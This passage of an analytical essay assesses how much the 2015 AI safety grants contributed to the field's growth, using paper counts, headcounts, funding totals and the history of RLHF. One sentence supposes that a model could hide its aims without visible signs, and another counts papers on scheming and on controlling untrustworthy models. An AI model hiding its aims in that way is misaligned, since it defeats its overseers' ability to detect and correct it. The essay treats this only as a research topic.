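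A wider definition would give a much larger field. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had earlier counted robustness and verification as safety, and of 1,882 papers they called safety research, Silva's first stage put only 27 per cent in that class. Silva also included only the main programmes of the ten conferences, leaving out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears. Some of the rise may come from researchers who used to post their work online and now submit it to conferences. That would still be a sign of a maturing field, because outsiders now review the work.

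Silva argues that safety research has displaced ethics research while ignoring harm to Black people. Fast growth supports this argument, but the narrow definition weakens it by keeping the totals low.

### The output of the 2015 round

In April 2017 Open Philanthropy cited FLI's count of 43 papers and 87 workshops as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across AI safety ideas. The 87 included workshops that grantees had only taken part in, so the funding did not create all of them. Nobody seems to have counted safety workshops since, but there are certainly many more now.

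The projects had been running for about a year and a half, so the 43 papers amount to about 29 a year. The ten conferences accepted 44 times that many safety papers in 2025, but only 34 in 2020. The two lists follow different rules, however. FLI counted any peer-reviewed paper by a grantee in any publication, including the one on hash functions. Even if only half of the 43 would have met Silva's definition and appeared at one of these conferences, that would be about 14 a year, or two-fifths of the 2020 total. The 2015 round probably produced a substantial part of the published safety research of its time, because there was so little of it.

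### Counting the people

In 2016, technical AI safety had about as many staff as a small university department. Seb Farquhar estimated for AI Impacts that MIRI, the largest group, had seven research fellows and that Google DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time researchers count as one), most of whom had joined at the end of the year. OpenAI and Google Brain probably had between 0.5 and 1.5 FTEs.

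According to the most detailed recent headcount, from September 2025, about 600 full-time equivalents worked in technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 100. The compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations that focused on AI safety or contributed significantly to it, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. The technical list has 70 organisations, three of which had closed by 2025, and the non-technical list has 45.

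Technical staff therefore doubled in three years, growing by about 26 per cent a year. A curve fitted to the whole period from 2010 gives 21 per cent. His 2022 curve predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but he found 620. Some of the difference could come from better searching, since an organisation he missed in 2022 but found in 2025 would look like growth.

The list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 staff, and its rows add up to 649 rather than the stated total of 645. Its numbers for AI companies, such as 40 for Anthropic and 15 for OpenAI, are an outsider's guesses and probably too low.

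A member of CHAI made a more important objection soon after the list appeared. He said it counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so left out many academics who do safety research without the label. It also missed Chinese institutes. He put CHAI's own technical staff at about 18 FTEs, not 10. The compiler agreed that he had used these organisations as a stand-in for the field.

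The conference count strongly supports this objection. The ten conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers in 2025. If the 620 people on the list had written all of them, they would have averaged more than two papers each, even with every paper credited to only one person. This isn't plausible, because many people on the list run training programmes or work in companies that publish little. Most people now writing safety papers must be professors and students who don't work for a safety organisation. They are probably the best evidence for the third mark of a field, the arrival of people with no tie to the early money, although nobody has traced who trained them.

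The non-technical total, by contrast, is too broad. It includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 25 at the Leverhulme centre in Cambridge, where one researcher thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was specifically about governing transformative AI.

### How much of the field descends from the early grants

The headcount can be used to estimate roughly how many people work in groups that grew out of the early grants. Six of the active technical groups have a direct connection to those grants, because either an early grant launched the group or a 2015 grantee founded it.

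| Group | Connection | Leader | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant | Stuart Russell | 10 |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Founded by Paul Christiano | Jacob Hilton | 4 |
| Truthful AI | Founded by Owain Evans | Evans | 3 |
| Transluce | Co-founded by Jacob Steinhardt | Steinhardt | 15 |
| Steinhardt's group at Berkeley | Steinhardt | Steinhardt | 9 |
| Vincent Conitzer's group at Carnegie Mellon | Conitzer | Conitzer | 8 |
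| **Total** | | | **49** |

The leaders are as commonly reported. Christiano no longer runs ARC, which belongs in the table only because he founded it.

The 49 FTEs are 8 per cent of the 620. Using CHAI's own figure of 18 would raise the share to 9 per cent, and removing the double entry for Apart Research would change it by at most half a percentage point. The share is similar on the policy side, at 48 of 489 FTEs, or 10 per cent. FHI's offshoot GovAI has 40 of these, MIRI has 5 and AI Impacts has 3.

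Including groups with a less direct link to the funding more than doubles the technical share. Three of CHAI's former doctoral students started or lead groups on the list: Adam Gleave's FAR AI (15 FTEs), Dylan Hadfield-Menell's laboratory at MIT (10) and Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety (5). METR (31), whose founder is a former CHAI intern, began as part of ARC. Two former FHI researchers also started groups, Stuart Armstrong's Aligned AI (2) and Jan Kulveit's group in Prague (5). These six groups have 68 FTEs, bringing the total to 117, or 19 per cent of the field.

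The total is easy to inflate. OpenAI received an early grant, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Rohin Shah went from CHAI to Google DeepMind. Adding the safety staff of all three companies because of these links would raise the total to 202, nearly a third of the field, but would provide no new evidence about what the grants did.

Even the strictest version doesn't show that these groups exist because of the grants. Four of the five 2015 grantees behind the 49 FTEs were already committed to AI safety, and the group of the fifth, Conitzer, makes up 1.3 per cent of the field. METR is on the longer list partly because its founder spent a few months as an intern.

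In 2016 the early grants reached a large part of the few people doing technical safety research, so almost any organisation that grew out of that group would trace back to an early grantee, whether or not the money had changed anything. A high share of organisations descended from grantees is therefore to be expected, and the low direct share, 8 per cent, is surprising.

No early grantee founded the largest newcomers, the UK government's AI Security Institute (50 FTEs on the list) and Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools (29 FTEs). Nearly four-fifths of the technical FTEs work for organisations that started in 2021 or later, after the 2015 round's awards had run out.

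The family tree also misses some of the grants' influence, because it leaves out researchers they trained who now work elsewhere and everyone who entered the field after reading a grantee's paper. Someone who joined the AI Security Institute because of Russell's work would count as having no connection.

### From $1.75 million to over a billion

Farquhar's estimates are the best record of early spending. He included organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the existential risk from machines much smarter than people, and estimated the relevant fraction for those that also did other work. He counted money when organisations spent it, not when donors announced it. For companies he assumed a cost of $300,000 a year per researcher, including computing. This assumption makes growth look larger than it was, because a researcher who moved from a non-profit to a company would add to the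 total without doing any more research. Several well-known researchers made that move in 2016.

| Year | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending, Farquhar's estimate |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Spending, Farquhar's estimate |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Spending, Farquhar's estimate |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Farquhar's forecast |
| 2023 | About $108 million | Commonly reported grants by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, plus a rough estimate for companies |
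| 2025 | About $566 million | Grants by the main funders, from Manifund's figures |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Expected grants by the main funders, from Manifund's figures |

Spending on AI safety nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. Grantees from FLI's 2015 round spent nothing that year and about $2.5 million in 2016, which was three-quarters of the $3.28 million increase in total spending. By one count, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes in 2016, compared with essentially two in 2014.

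Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders with their giving in 2025 and their expected giving in 2026. Manifund, itself one of the 13, runs a website where donors fund projects directly. The 2025 figures add up to $566 million, 86 times Farquhar's total for 2016. That sum counts some money twice, because some of the funders give to one another, and it includes many grants that cover several years. If organisations spread the $566 million over three years, they would spend about $190 million a year, still 29 times the 2016 total. However, the 2025 sum leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which Farquhar included.

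Single grants now exceed what the whole field used to spend. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that funders committed more than four times the field's entire 2016 spending to Gleave's organisation in 2025. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, which is about three times the value of all the early grants combined.

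*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Manifund's figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher, at $409 million, because it includes all of two funds, one of which also pays for work on other global risks.

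These numbers bear on the fourth mark, whether other funders pay. Coefficient Giving gave 72 per cent of the $566 million in 2025. Manifund's forecasts imply a share of 54 per cent in 2026, or 62 per cent without the $250 million they include from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation would be a major new funder, but by November 2026 it had not published a list of its AI grants.

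The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the second-oldest large donor, is also less separate from Coefficient Giving than it was. Jaan Tallinn used to fund its grants alone, but in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving, joined him and is paying $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. Together, the two funders account for 57 per cent of the money expected in 2026.

Some of the rest comes from funders with no known part in the early grants. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and takes none from the major AI companies, planned to reach about $100 million in 2026. Government money is still modest by comparison. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of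 it.

FLI's eight grants for 2025 came to $7.08 million, slightly more than it awarded in the 2015 round. The 2015 awards were twice what the whole field spent that year, while the 2025 grants were about 1 per cent of what the main funders gave.

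## Which funded projects would have happened anyway

How much the field gained from the 2015 round depends on how many of the 37 projects would have happened without the money. The grantees' own accounts are weak evidence, since few people will tell a funder that its grant made no difference. The best evidence comes from people who read the proposals but received no grant themselves.

### The funder's own review

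In April 2017 Open Philanthropy published its impressions of the projects, which came mainly from two people who had helped to shape the round. Daniel Dewey had helped FLI run it while he was a researcher at FHI, and had since become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risks. Howie Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact with FLI during the round. FLI's staff read the text before it was published. Open Philanthropy named hardly any projects, because it did not want to harm anyone's reputation with rough impressions. Dewey had low confidence in his judgments, since nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

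He thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed unlikely to have happened without the round, and looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Six projects were about policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy thought it somewhat likely that at least some of these would have happened anyway, and it would probably not have funded them directly. Eight awards went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, who were also somewhat likely to have done similar work regardless. The last two went to CFAR and its summer programme, both of which had since received grants from Open Philanthropy.

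These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 projects, and fewer if any overlap. Katja Grace's AI Impacts, for example, could be on both the policy list and the effective altruism list. That leaves at least eight projects undescribed. They are probably academic projects that Dewey did not find promising enough to put with the nine.

Some of these judgments are better informed than others. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy, lists its staff's ties to the applicants in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Five applicants had worked for FHI or were associated with it, and another was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. Two proposals came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where a GiveWell analyst was a trustee. People with these ties could make a good guess at what applicants they knew would do without a grant, but they had much less idea what, for example,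 a professor of programming languages would do.

### Between a quarter and three-quarters

In the table, a project is additional if nothing much like it would have happened without the round. The strict reading counts only the nine projects that Open Philanthropy explicitly thought unlikely to have happened otherwise. The generous reading counts everything except the eight effective altruist projects and one policy project, which is excluded because "at least some" must mean at least one. The odds in the last two columns are guesses based on Open Philanthropy's phrases.

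| Group | Projects | Strict | Generous | Chance that each was additional | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially likely to help the field grow | 4 | 0 | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| Promising, unlikely to have happened otherwise | 9 | 9 | 9 | 80% | 7.2 |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Effective altruism | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 3.2 |
| CFAR and its summer programme | 2 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
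| Not described | 8 | 0 | 8 | 30% | 2.4 |
| **Total** | **37** | **9 (24%)** | **28 (76%)** | | **20 (54%)** |

Both ends of the range are implausible. The strict reading assumes that the four projects Dewey valued most would all have happened anyway, and the generous reading assumes that none of the eight undescribed ones would have. A little over half is a reasonable central guess, but it is uncertain, since raising or lowering all the probabilities by 20 percentage points changes the estimate to 27 or 13 projects.

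The share of the money that was additional is probably lower than the share of the projects, because Nick Bostrom's centre received 22 per cent of the money and might have been funded anyway. The centre belongs with either the policy projects or the effective altruist ones. The Leverhulme Trust's grant for a similar centre a few months later shows that money was available elsewhere. If Bostrom's centre was not additional and the other projects cost the average $145,000 each, 19 per cent of the money was additional on the strict reading and 61 per cent on the generous one.

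A project might also have happened without its grant, but on a smaller scale. AI Impacts was already running when Grace won her award, and she proposed to continue two studies that were under way. It would probably have survived without FLI. But FHI's money lasted only until September 2015, and FLI's paid for the following year. Without it, AI Impacts might have become a website that Grace updated in her spare time.

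Judging by the list of grantees, the projects least likely to have happened without the funding were mostly not the ones that lasted. The grantees who stayed in the field were mostly those who already cared about the subject, and many of them would have done something similar without FLI. Professors from other specialties were less likely to have started a safety project on their own, but they seldom made safety their main work. Open Philanthropy didn't name the projects in its groups, so this is an inference from the groups as a whole.

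### What the extra $1.2 million bought

Open Philanthropy was more definite about its own contribution. When it decided to add money, about eight of the 37 eventual winners were below the funding cutoff. This is consistent with the $1,186,000 it gave, which divided by eight is $148,000, almost exactly the average award. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it "very unlikely" that the round would otherwise have funded these proposals. By 2017 it was less sure, because FLI might have funded some of them by reducing other awards.

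Open Philanthropy judged from the eight projects' first-year reports that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Grantees write such reports for their funders, so six is more likely to be too high than too low. Still, the result suggests that FLI had good proposals left when Musk's $6 million ran out. Open Philanthropy gave no such figures for the other 29 projects, so we can't tell whether the last eight did worse than the rest.

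The eight might also have found money outside the round, though in 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it "far from clear that the majority" of the round's projects would have done so.

Open Philanthropy also claimed some credit for its adviser Dario Amodei. He argued for 11 first-round proposals, of which ten reached the second round and four won awards. Open Philanthropy doubted that the four would have reached the second round without him. But because the budget was limited, he mostly changed which projects won and had little effect on how many did. Open Philanthropy also took the four awards as a sign that he had improved the panel. This is weak evidence, because he sat on the panel that made the awards and about half of all invited proposals won.

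Lempel's work may have mattered more. He rearranged the budgets of about ten projects to fit the rule of equal yearly payments, and he thought some of their value would otherwise have been lost. He believed taking part had been worth the money, but was less confident it had been worth his time.

### Relabelled research

Some funded projects may have been work that researchers would have done anyway and relabeled as safety research. The funder can count the resulting papers, but the field gains little that it would not have had without the funding.

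Scientists elsewhere admit to similar habits. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* (2024), researchers reported choosing topics and methods by what they thought would win money. One said that a large proposal may serve mainly to raise income, with a small part going to the research the applicant cares about. A scientist interviewed for *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* (2022) said, "You position yourself where the funding is." These scientists were adjusting their topics. Relabelling a project is easier, because only the proposal has to change.

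The small size of FLI's awards made it likely that some of the funded projects would have happened anyway. Many projects received $60,000 a year, which was too little to fund one graduate student even before overheads. FLI allowed universities to take up to 15 per cent for these, which could leave about $52,000. Professors already have a salary and mostly use grants to hire people. If a grant is too small to hire anyone, the professor has to pay a student partly from another grant, which has its own subject. The easiest project to carry out is then one that satisfies both funders, and it will usually be close to what the group already does.

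FLI told finalists that small proposals stood a better chance and, according to GiveWell, urged them to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". Smaller budgets let FLI support more people, but gave each of them less reason to change the direction of their research.

FLI also paid its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants, because of how its own funding worked. Open Philanthropy called this a minor lesson and noted that longer grants would have made it easier for grantees to plan hires. It seems more than minor, because a professor can't safely promise a new student several years of pay from a one-year grant, and new students are the people most likely to start new work.

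The call for proposals was also broad. It described the aim of making AI beneficial as "a significant expansion in the definition of the field", and some applicants were unsure what was eligible. Stefano Ermon's project shows how well existing work could fit. According to the Future of Life Institute, he presented his methods for reasoning about probabilities as a way for self-driving cars and other machines to avoid "catastrophic failures". His 2016 paper on hash functions continued research he had begun as a doctoral student at Cornell, with Bart Selman among his co-authors. He would very probably have written it without the $250,000 grant, though it may still be useful for safety.

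In 2015 GiveWell named the projects of Ermon, Thomas Dietterich, Manuela Veloso and Grace as examples of directions it found particularly promising. Two of the four, Dietterich and Grace, still work at least partly on AI safety. GiveWell was right to stress its low confidence, because nobody could tell from a proposal who would stay in the field.

It is unknown how many of the 37 grantees relabelled their work. The obvious test is to compare each grantee's papers from before and after the award, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

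Open Philanthropy responded by no longer relying on written proposals. In a talk, Dewey (2017) described a "personal, hands-on approach" to academic grants, because the research it wanted was unusual and hard to explain. It gave some professors planning grants first, so that its staff could discuss their interests with them. At a workshop for grantees and possible grantees, Dewey was pleased to see academics exploring ideas close to their old fields from a new angle. These academics had changed subject only slightly, but Open Philanthropy could at least check that they had.

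### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to make a larger change of topic. He used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow one, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how close each scientist's earlier work was to the topic and looked at who applied. If scientists pass up money for a topic slightly outside their own, the amount indicates how reluctant they are to switch.

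Myers (2019) estimated in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary for general readers, that changing a scientist's work by 30 per cent costs roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant. FLI's average project award was under 4 per cent of that amount. Myers also counts money in expectation, meaning the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. About one in eight applicants won in 2015, so the average award was worth about $18,000 to someone deciding whether to apply.

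The dollar figures apply poorly to AI because medical laboratories are expensive, while a theorist in computer science needs little besides students and time. The ratios may apply better. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a fairly small change of direction required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies usual funds of about $330,000 a year. For a computer scientist with $100,000 a year, the same ratio would mean an extra $300,000, still five times what many of FLI's projects received.

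Changing subject was probably cheaper in AI, because a computer scientist does not need new animals or equipment to take up a new problem. In 2015 many AI researchers were moving to deep learning without anyone paying them to. Some of FLI's applicants already wanted to work on safety, having read *Superintelligence* or signed the open letter. Myers estimated how much funding scientists need before they will leave a topic they prefer, but applicants who already preferred safety needed only enough to cover their research costs. Their projects were also the most likely to happen without the grants.

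Another of Myers's results probably applies better here, because it doesn't depend on what a laboratory costs. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. Most of the 2015 projects ended by 2018, so a similar fade would have been complete by the early 2020s. Only one of the 25 people the round drew in now works mainly on AI safety, which fits this pattern but is only suggestive, because the roster doesn't include losing applicants for comparison.

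Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the NIH's targeted grants may have been productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost. FLI likewise attracted very strong researchers, so a modest amount of their attention could have been worth $145,000 even if they never changed their research focus.

Changing subjects also has disadvantages for scientists. "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology" reports that the further researchers move from their past subjects, the less impact their work has. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee praised the paper's data but thought that it explored the benefits of moving too little, and that slow rewards or changing tastes at journals might explain part of the result. An established professor who took FLI's money and moved completely might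 therefore have been cited less.

Students are easier to move into a new field, but they face a penalty too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants who change discipline do worse in doctoral admissions and, if they enrol, are less likely to graduate. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline removed about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, though the evidence is only suggestive. Moving to AI safety from another part of computer science is a smaller change, but the result hints at a benefit that a project-by-project count leaves out. A professor with some standing in AI safety could vouch for students who wanted to enter it, even if the professor's own funded project would have happened anyway.

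### A workshop in New York

A grant too small to change a professor's research could still help pay for a meeting, such as Jacob Steinhardt's workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", held in New York on 23 June at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how to make systems cope with hostile or unfamiliar inputs, how systems can detect changes in their surroundings, and how people can monitor them well enough to step in. Researchers could work on any of these questions without believing that AI might destroy humanity.

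Steinhardt, Dietterich, Percy Liang and Adrian Weller, four of the workshop's six organisers, had won awards in 2015. The other two, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at MIRI. The workshop therefore brought together established academics and people who had worried about advanced AI for years, which is what a field-building grant is supposed to do.

The workshop ran again that year at NIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of CHAI among the organisers. In their call for papers, also titled *CfP*, they acknowledged support from Open Philanthropy and added the question of how machines can learn what people value. According to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the Cambridge centre co-sponsored that edition, which featured 29 papers. ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* records that the conference hosted the workshop again in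 2017, and that by then the organisers were inviting people from game theory, cognitive science and security.

Steinhardt could probably have held a workshop without FLI. He was committed to the subject, Liang was his doctoral adviser, and conference workshops are cheap. It is less likely that the same organisers would have come together without the round. Dietterich and Weller came to AI safety from other specialties, and having a recent president of the AAAI among the organisers must have made the workshop look more respectable to people who had never heard of MIRI. The workshop was not one of the 37 projects, so neither the strict nor the generous reading includes it.

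## Whether the field would have emerged without the grants

A little over half of the projects in the 2015 round probably needed FLI's money, but a field can lose half of its early projects and still grow, because other researchers may take up the same questions or the same people may return to them with other funding. The early grants' effect on the whole field depends on what else would have been missing without them.

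| Missing | Still there | Likely state of the field in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the early grants | Jaan Tallinn, the Leverhulme Trust, MIRI's other donors, company teams, and Open Philanthropy from 2018 | Much the same field, perhaps a year behind |
| All donors who gave because of the risks of advanced AI | Company teams, ordinary university research, government programmes | Plenty of research on language models, few non-profits or training programmes, little work on governing advanced AI |
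| Everyone who worried about advanced AI before it existed | Ordinary AI research and AI ethics | Work on making models obedient and hard to abuse, under other names, and very little on losing control of them |

The last row is the most speculative, because the two companies that led AI research might have been different too. Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 largely because he feared what advanced AI might do. Shane Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines before he co-founded DeepMind, and he and his partners reportedly met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by MIRI under its earlier name. Nobody knows what AI research would look like without those companies, and it is even harder to say what AI safety research would look like.

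### The case that it would have come anyway

Deep learning fails in ways that anyone can see, so researchers would have noticed the problems without the grants. By 2014 they had shown that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misidentify it. Later, language models made up facts and produced abusive text, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives such behaviour as a reason for the work.

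But public failures mostly attract research on the kinds of problems they reveal. A model that hides its aims, or helps someone build a weapon, may give no public sign of trouble until it is too late. By 2020, deep learning systems had been failing publicly for years, yet only one conference paper in 200 was about AI safety in the narrow sense.

The field that did emerge also concentrates on visible failures, which weakens this reply. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva counted between 2020 and 2025, only 28 were mainly about scheming and deception, the control of untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. The count leaves out company websites and blogs, where some of this research appears. Even so, most of the published work is of a kind that ordinary researchers might have started on their own.

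Commercial demand is another reason to expect that the field would have emerged without the grants. A company that sells access to a language model will lose customers if the model ignores what they ask for. OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on requests that customers had typed into its website, so it was solving its customers' problem as well as a safety problem. However, a company has this motive only once it has something to sell, and OpenAI did not begin selling access to its models until 2020. Commercial demand also favours research on whether a model does what users want, and gives much less reason to study whether a model that behaves well in tests would do so elsewhere.

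Companies also hired safety researchers early. Seb Farquhar estimated for AI Impacts that companies spent $0.7 million on AI safety in 2015, while university groups doing technical safety research spent nothing. DeepMind accounted for $0.4 million of that, and Google Brain and OpenAI for $0.15 million each. In 2016, after FLI's money had reached the universities, university technical projects spent a little over $1 million and the three companies spent $1.6 million.

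At Farquhar's figure of $300,000 a year per company researcher, $0.7 million pays for only two or three people. OpenAI is unlikely to have spent $150,000 on safety in 2015, since it was founded that December. The zero for universities is also partly an assumption, because Farquhar supposed that FLI's grantees would spend nothing until 2016 and left out mainstream research on verifying software. Companies funded safety research without grants, but in 2015 they funded less of it than one well-funded professor could.

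By 2020 most of the early grants had run out, and safety papers were still rare. Safety's share of papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT's release. If the grants had built the field, one would expect more growth while they lasted.

The usual reply, that fields take time, is plausible but is weak evidence for the grants, because it would fit almost any later growth, whatever caused it. A doctoral student who started in 2017 would finish around 2022 and could supervise others only after that, so ChatGPT may have brought many newcomers to a subject that already had teachers. The careers of Hadfield-Menell and Steinhardt, who now run their own groups, fit this account well.

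### The case that the grants mattered

According to AI Impacts, several key researchers moved from MIRI, FLI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016. Jan Leike left FHI for DeepMind, and Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, also joined DeepMind. Farquhar's figure for OpenAI's safety spending that year amounts to one full-time and one half-time person, apparently Christiano and Dario Amodei. On a team of two or three, such moves determine what the team works on.

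These moves show that companies depended on people who already worried about advanced AI, and on the donors who had supported them for years. They show less about the early grants, because MIRI and FHI had other funding until 2015, Krakovna was not a grantee, and Christiano chose his subject before he applied. If FLI and Open Philanthropy had given nothing, DeepMind could probably have hired the same people in the same year.

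People in the field also wrote its research agenda early. In February 2017 Farquhar thought that MIRI still had the largest coherent programme, and he wanted more researchers inside mainstream AI to take up the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". That paper gave newcomers problems they could work on without believing in superintelligence, but most of its authors had no award from the 2015 round. Silva found only 37 conference papers in six years on MIRI's own agenda, which Open Philanthropy funded directly.

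The best argument for the early grants is that they helped make the field respectable. AI Impacts and others date the field's growth from *Superintelligence*, a popular book, and young fields that begin with popular books can make enemies. Muehlhauser found that advocates of cryonics and of molecular nanotechnology had courted the public before doing much technical work, and had disparaged scientists in neighboring fields. Those scientists then shut them out. According to one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only firm that supplied suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser was very unsure whether such quarrels had much effect on either field's growth, and both fields also made claims that scientists found hard to believe.

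AI safety faced a similar danger in 2014. Its best-known book was aimed at general readers, and its largest technical group worked outside universities on mathematics that most AI researchers did not use. The 2015 round gave 25 people from other specialties, including several AAAI presidents, money and a reason to take part. Few of them changed subject, but the topic became harder to dismiss as a hobby of outsiders. Open Philanthropy also thought that press coverage had become more accurate and sympathetic by 2017, though it did not know how large the change was or how much of it the round had caused.

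The open letter probably gave the field much of its respectability, at almost no cost. Leading researchers had signed it before FLI chose any projects, so the field would probably have gained that respectability even without the grants. The grants added papers and workshops, which are better evidence of interest than signatures.

### The origins of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of which outputs are better. Safety researchers developed it and companies made it a standard part of their products, so its history is a test of both the case that the field would have emerged without the grants and the case that it wouldn't have.

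Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software to play Atari games and to move simulated robots without letting it see the score. They showed people two clips of the software's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second program, the reward predictor, learned to score the clips. If it gave the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicted that a person would prefer the first with probability

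e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Chess ratings convert the difference between two players into a chance of winning in much the same way. The software was trained to maximise predicted reward while people kept comparing clips of its newer attempts. They had to judge less than 1 per cent of what it did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define.

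The early grants paid for little of the work on "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". Christiano was the only one of its six authors on FLI's list of grantees, and his award was $50,000. Three of the others worked at DeepMind, which needed no grant. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI came in March 2017, three months before the paper, too late to have made much difference.

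The intellectual influence is larger. Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom and Russell on the danger of machines whose goals differ from ours, and noted that their method could be seen as a special case of the game between a person and a robot that Hadfield-Menell and his Berkeley advisers had described. But Hadfield-Menell must have done most of that work before CHAI received its grant.

Five years later Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's own answers, and a reward predictor learned from the rankings. People preferred answers from a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Of the paper's 20 authors, two, Ouyang and Christiano, had won awards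 in 2015, and none was among CHAI's 18 former doctoral students. Counting by employer suggests the grants mattered more, since OpenAI had received the largest early grant, but OpenAI also had far more money from other sources.

Much similar work was done without any safety funding. Riad Akrour and his colleagues had used the same basic approach on simpler problems by 2012, and researchers had trained software on human feedback since at least 2009. Christiano's group scaled the idea up to modern neural networks, collecting about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time. Others used human feedback to improve translation and dialogue systems before 2020. In 2021 researchers at Google and a collaboration around the company Hugging Face trained models called FLAN and T0 on large collections of standard language tasks rephrased as instructions,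 mainly so that the models could do tasks they had not seen before.

FLAN and T0 show that instruction-following was coming, but they were much weaker substitutes for InstructGPT in OpenAI's test. Judges preferred InstructGPT to a common baseline 73 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for OpenAI's version of FLAN and 27 per cent for its version of T0. The test favoured OpenAI, because its customers supplied the requests and its contractors judged the answers, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

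Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". In his view, his team did it before it mattered commercially, and somebody else would have done it once it did. He thought John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who he believed had led the work on ChatGPT, would have found this method or an equally good one. But he also recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to, and many people in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments.

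A critic replying to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that, by the time of ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other company focused on making AI more capable that had set up RLHF, and its founders came from OpenAI. The critic also thought Schulman was a poor example, because he cared about safety too. The critic put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which gave rivals even longer to copy the method.

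DeepMind is a partial exception, because it published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, two months before ChatGPT came out. But Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Sparrow paper, had started OpenAI's team for training language models with feedback before he moved to DeepMind. So the critic seems right that nearly everyone who did this early belonged to one small circle.

The history of RLHF would have changed very little without the early grants, but more without the people who worried about advanced AI. A fair guess is that RLHF would have come up to about three years later without those people, since OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019 and the commercial rush began with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. That delay could have mattered for the published field too, because 398 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers are about training models to behave as intended.

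### A comparison with AI ethics

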